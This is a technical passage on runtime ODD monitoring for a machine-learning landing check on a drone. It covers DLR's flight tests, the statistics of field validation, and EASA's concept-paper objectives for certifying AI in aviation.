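A DLR team has flight-tested an ODD monitor on a drone standing in for an air taxi. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe a neural network that detects people on a landing pad using images from a downward-facing camera. If it detects anyone, the air taxi has to abort the landing. The team flew the tests in October 2022 at an airfield near Cochstedt, Germany, with mannequins in place of people.

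Engineers wrote this ODD by hand, using the available training data and their own judgment. It is much narrower than the drone's overall operational domain.

| Parameter | Drone's operational domain | Network's ODD | Planned values in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0–100 m | 20–50 m | 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 80 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s | 5 and 15 m/s |
| Camera tilt | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° | 0°, and 45° forward and backward |

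The ODD also confined the drone to four overlapping zones of the airfield. The monitor compared each parameter with its limits separately, so this ODD is a box that does not represent relations between parameters.

Only a second monitor, which checked the camera images, used limits fitted to data. It calculated each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and share of edges, then compared them with the values in the training images. To check all four together, the team used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the average training image and accounts for correlations between the measures. A cutoff on this distance encloses the training images in a single ellipsoid, which is a much simpler data-derived region than autoSAFE's. The flights therefore don't test a method like autoSAFE, but they show how developers can test the boundary that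 such a method produces.

The team made twelve flights along the same waypoints and recorded 6,993 images. Six of the flights had a planned height, speed or camera tilt outside the ODD. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand, marking 684 objects, and compared these with the network's detections. In the table, precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of marked objects that the network found.

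| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Images inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The network clearly works better inside the ODD than outside it. This is direct evidence about performance, which the DLR study of VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS doesn't provide.

However, the flights don't show that the limits are in the right place. The team planned no flights between 40 and 80 metres, so an upper height limit of 45 or 75 metres would have sorted the flights the same way as the chosen limit of 50. The speed limit could also have been anywhere between 5 and 15 m/s, and the tilt limit anywhere between 0° and 45°. Only the lower height limit had planned flights close to it, at 15 and 20 metres. To locate the other limits, the team would have to fly at several values around each one, changing one parameter at a time.

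The paper also doesn't give separate scores for the excluded images, so it is unclear how many of them the network would have handled correctly. If half of the marked objects were in images inside the ODD, the network must have found about 15% of the objects in the excluded images. But even with a low average, the network could have worked well in one of the excluded conditions.

Even inside the ODD, the network missed about one object in eight. Misses are the dangerous errors in a landing check because the aircraft could land on someone. Torens and colleagues suggest that the drone could hover for a few seconds and examine the scene several times. If misses were independent, three looks would reduce the miss rate from 13% to 0.2%. But a person who blends into the background in one image will probably blend into the next, so the improvement would be smaller.

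### A fault outside the listed parameters

For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so its height, speed and tilt were all inside the ODD. A monitor that checked only those parameters would have accepted every image.

The share of edges revealed the fault, as it was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar with and without the tape, so none of them would have been enough to detect it. This is a good result, but only for one severe fault that the researchers created themselves. A thin film of dirt might give values between 0.01 and 0.1, and the researchers would then have to decide how much blur the network can tolerate.

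The monitor also depends on estimates that can be wrong. It calculated height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a stored map from the drone's altitude, measured by satellite positioning. If the map showed the ground 10 metres too high, the monitor could accept a flight at 60 metres as one at 50.

The DLR team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the detections and warnings appeared on a video feed for an operator on the ground. This makes the tests closest to silent running. They show that the monitor can identify conditions in which the network performs badly, but not that a fallback would start in time or land the aircraft safely. The team also left out some hardware requirements for certification, such as running the network and its monitor on independent computers, since a single fault on a shared computer could disable both.

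### What field data can measure

The simplest measurement is how often conditions leave the ODD. Developers should count the number of exits and the time spent outside, since a monitor that keeps switching a system on and off can be disruptive even if the total time outside is short. Torens and colleagues note that frequent exits make a component less available, so the developer may need a more capable component or a fallback that performs nearly as well. In their design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows the pilot how many it has rejected in the last 30 seconds.

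Some exits in the field are false alarms, because conditions were still within what the designers intended or because the system would have worked anyway. Developers should count these two kinds separately. An engineer can judge the intended conditions from the written ODD, but judging whether the system would have worked requires its unused outputs and the correct answer. For the landing network, someone has to check where the people are in the rejected images.

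Failures inside the ODD are more serious, because the monitor gives no warning of them. A developer who finds several should look for a common factor. If they all occur within a narrow range of a listed parameter, a tighter boundary may be enough. If not, a parameter may be missing, as air temperature was for the take-off component.

To find a factor that the ODD omits, the developer needs a log that covers more than the ODD's parameters. Signals that are easy to record, such as time of day, software version and sensor temperature, are worth logging even if nobody expects them to matter.

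### What field data cannot measure

Developers can't calculate the recall of a data-derived ODD from field data, because they have no formula for the true region. They can only calculate the share of encountered conditions that the monitor accepted. For example, a monitor might accept 98% of conditions during a summer of flights and then reject most conditions in winter.

They can, however, estimate how often unfamiliar conditions will appear. Suppose a developer divides the parameter space into cells and sorts 3,000 independent encounters into them. If 30 cells contain exactly one encounter, the chance that the next encounter falls in an empty cell is roughly 30/3,000, or 1%. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. It works because the number of cells visited only once indicates how many others the sample narrowly missed.

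The estimate shows how often new conditions occur, but not how much of the ODD they fill or whether the system can handle them. The empty cells might make up a third of the ODD's volume yet account for only 1% of encounters, and they might include the few conditions in which the system fails.

Precision has a similar problem. The system may work in a condition that the monitor accepts but the designers meant to exclude. Without an independently specified boundary, the outcome doesn't show whether accepting the condition was an error.

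### How many clean trials are enough?

The limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) on the failure rate after n clean trials follows from a short calculation. If the system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a limit with 95% confidence, the developer finds the p for which this chance is 5%. With 3,000 trials,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%.

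If the true failure rate were higher than this limit, fewer than 5% of such test campaigns would end without a failure. The limit is approximately 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This approximation is called the rule of three.

One failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. A developer who had one failure and still wanted a limit of 0.1% would need about 4,700 trials in total. If the developer instead retrains the system to fix the fault, the earlier trials no longer describe the system in use, and the count should start again.

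A system's true failure rate also has to be far below the limit that the test establishes for the system to have a good chance of passing. At a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 95% chance, its true rate would have to be about 0.0017%, nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

Field trials alone can't establish very low failure rates before a system enters service. To show that a system fails less than once in a million flight hours, a developer would need about three million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need ten years to fly that many hours.

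The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If 30 of 3,000 clean landings took place in snow, the limit for landings in snow is 9.5%. An operator who moved the system to a snowier airport couldn't rely on the overall limit of 0.1%.

### Why consecutive records are not independent

A developer who counts every record as a separate trial could reach 3,000 trials quickly but would overstate the evidence. The DLR landing network can process up to 15 images per second, so it could process 3,000 in 200 seconds, but those images would show much the same people on the same pad in the same light. If the network recognises a person in one image, it will very probably do so in the next, so the second image provides little new evidence.

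Records from a single aircraft encounter share pilots, weather and sensors, so if one of these causes a failure, many records may fail together.

The effect on the sample size can be estimated roughly. If each flight contributes m records, and failures in two records from the same flight have a correlation of ρ, then n records are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 3,000 records from 30 flights, with 100 records per flight and a correlation of 0.3. They are worth about 98 independent records, so the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 3%. If every flight either fails completely or succeeds completely, the correlation is 1 and the developer has only 30 trials. The formula comes from estimating averages, so it is only a guide when there are no failures, and the correlation itself is hard to estimate without any.

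It is safer to count whole events, such as landings or encounters, as trials. DLR's 6,993 images came from only twelve flights. Even if the network had made no errors, twelve independent trials would give a limit of 22%. Counting only the five flights with planned conditions inside the ODD and a clear lens would raise the limit to 45%. These figures are still optimistic, because all the flights used the same airfield and route in the same week.

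The DLR comparison still has value because the difference in recall between 0.51 and 0.87 is large and the team varied the conditions deliberately. But 587 labelled images provide much less evidence about future landings than 587 separate landings would.

### What EASA asks for

The second issue of EASA's concept paper has an objective that deals directly with the choice of ODD. Under DM-08, a developer has to confirm that the ODD is appropriate, along with the data used to train and test the model. EASA expects this to include:

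- checking that the developer has identified the input space correctly;
- reassessing the ODD itself;
- checking that the data sets meet their requirements;
- checking that the test data cover the whole ODD.

Developers can finish this work only after verifying the model on the hardware that will run it, so they can still correct the ODD late in development. Under the concept paper, developers may also make the ODD narrower than the operational domain to keep the model in conditions where it performs well enough. DLR's landing network is an example.

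DM-08 doesn't set a minimum score for the ODD, such as an IoU of 0.9. Werner and colleagues note that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. EASA's concept paper does suggest some methods, such as dividing the parameter space into cells and counting the data points in each, as DLR did for VerticalCAS. EASA also expects developers to evaluate performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. Checking pairs is a useful minimum, but it can miss a problem that appears only when three parameters combine, such as height difference, vertical rate and time to closest approach.

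Once the system is in service, two more objectives apply. Under SA-02, the developer is expected to identify which data to record, partly to check that assumptions about the ODD still hold. Under SA-03, the developer is expected to set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. A developer could meet part of SA-03 by setting a maximum share of flight time outside the ODD and reviewing the figure every three months. EASA also wants data on near misses, and suggests repeating the original safety analysis with operational data to see whether safety margins have shrunk.

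EASA expects a monitor to detect when conditions leave the ODD, and other functions to then take over. In DLR's design, the system would ignore the network and hand control to a pilot. Such a handover may not be possible for all the systems covered by the proposed third issue of EASA's guidance, which adds advanced automation, because EASA says the human user of such a system may be remote or absent. Without a pilot to take over, a false alarm could create a hazard if the automatic fallback is less capable than the system it replaces.

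The third issue is not yet final. EASA published the second issue in March 2024 and the proposed third on 3 June 2026, according to its paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The comment period ended on 12 August. In early December, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still listed the document as "Proposed Issue 3". According to Christensen and colleagues, the proposed issue keeps counterparts of all three objectives, but divides ODD appropriateness between two objectives and renumbers the two on continuous safety assessment as CRA-02 and CRA-03.

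The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is developing formal rules separately. EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses to comments on this proposal, and that a second proposal would follow. Developers therefore have a fairly clear idea of the evidence EASA wants, but the final requirements could still change.

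### Where a derived ODD is only partial support

Christensen and colleagues compared autoSAFE with selected objectives in the concept paper. They say the results could contribute to a safety case, but they do not claim compliance. The table covers eight of the objectives.

| Objective in the second issue | What autoSAFE can contribute | What the developer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03: define the ODD's parameters | An explicit region that includes relations between parameters | Records that can be traced to the wider operational domain |
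| DA-04: set data quality requirements | Low affinities that reveal gaps in the records | Evidence for other requirements, such as accuracy and integrity |
| DA-07: validate the requirements | Measured differences from an independently written ODD | Expert review |
| DM-08: confirm that the ODD is appropriate | Precision and recall, if an independent ODD exists | An independent ODD, and evidence that the final choice is appropriate |
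| LM-12: verify the trained model's stability | Suggested test cases near the boundary or in poorly covered areas | Tests of how the model's outputs respond to disturbances |
| SA-02: identify data to record | Operating conditions and their affinities | Secure storage and retrieval, and a way to detect distribution shift |
| SA-03: set metrics and thresholds | A membership score and threshold | Safety targets, review periods and a link between affinity and safety |
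| EXP-19: warn users of unsafe conditions | A signal that support from the records is falling | Evidence of what is unsafe, and a warning that arrives in time |

The entry for DM-08 describes the method's most serious limitation. AutoSAFE is most useful when nobody has a reliable ODD, but measuring its precision and recall requires one for comparison. A developer without an independent ODD could use field outcomes as evidence instead, if the trials cover enough of the region.

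EASA wants experts to check the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another. Experts can read a table of ranges directly, but they can't review 622,110 kernels one by one, so the developer would have to prepare cross-sections of the region or lists of conditions where it differs from the experts' expectations.

For SA-03 and EXP-19, the developer has to establish what a given affinity means for safety. With a 10% false-exclusion budget, the calibrated threshold for VerticalCAS is 0.9923. A pilot might find an affinity of 0.98 reassuring, even though it is below the threshold and the condition is already outside the region. Field trials could show whether failures become more common as affinity falls. If they don't, the score can still identify unfamiliar conditions, but it shouldn't be used to measure danger.

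### Comparing the three kinds of test

The table compares field validation with the two kinds of test that come before it. A developer needs all three, because an error that one of them can't reveal may be easy to find with another.

| | Synthetic benchmark | Test on recorded data | Field validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of truth | A formula for the known region | An independent ODD or labelled records, if available | Observed outcomes and the designers' written intentions |
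| Sampling | Any number of independent points, anywhere the developer chooses | Whatever the log contains, often in correlated tracks | Conditions met in operation, with few independent events and very few rare ones |
| Visible errors | False inclusions and exclusions, and their distance from the boundary | Rejected valid records, gaps in coverage, and false inclusions where outside labels exist | Exits, false alarms, failures inside the ODD and signs of missing parameters |
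| Blind spots | Sensor faults, missing parameters and unsafe conditions, unless the developer builds them in | Conditions nobody recorded, and how people and equipment respond to the new system | Conditions not yet met, very rare failures and recall over the true region |
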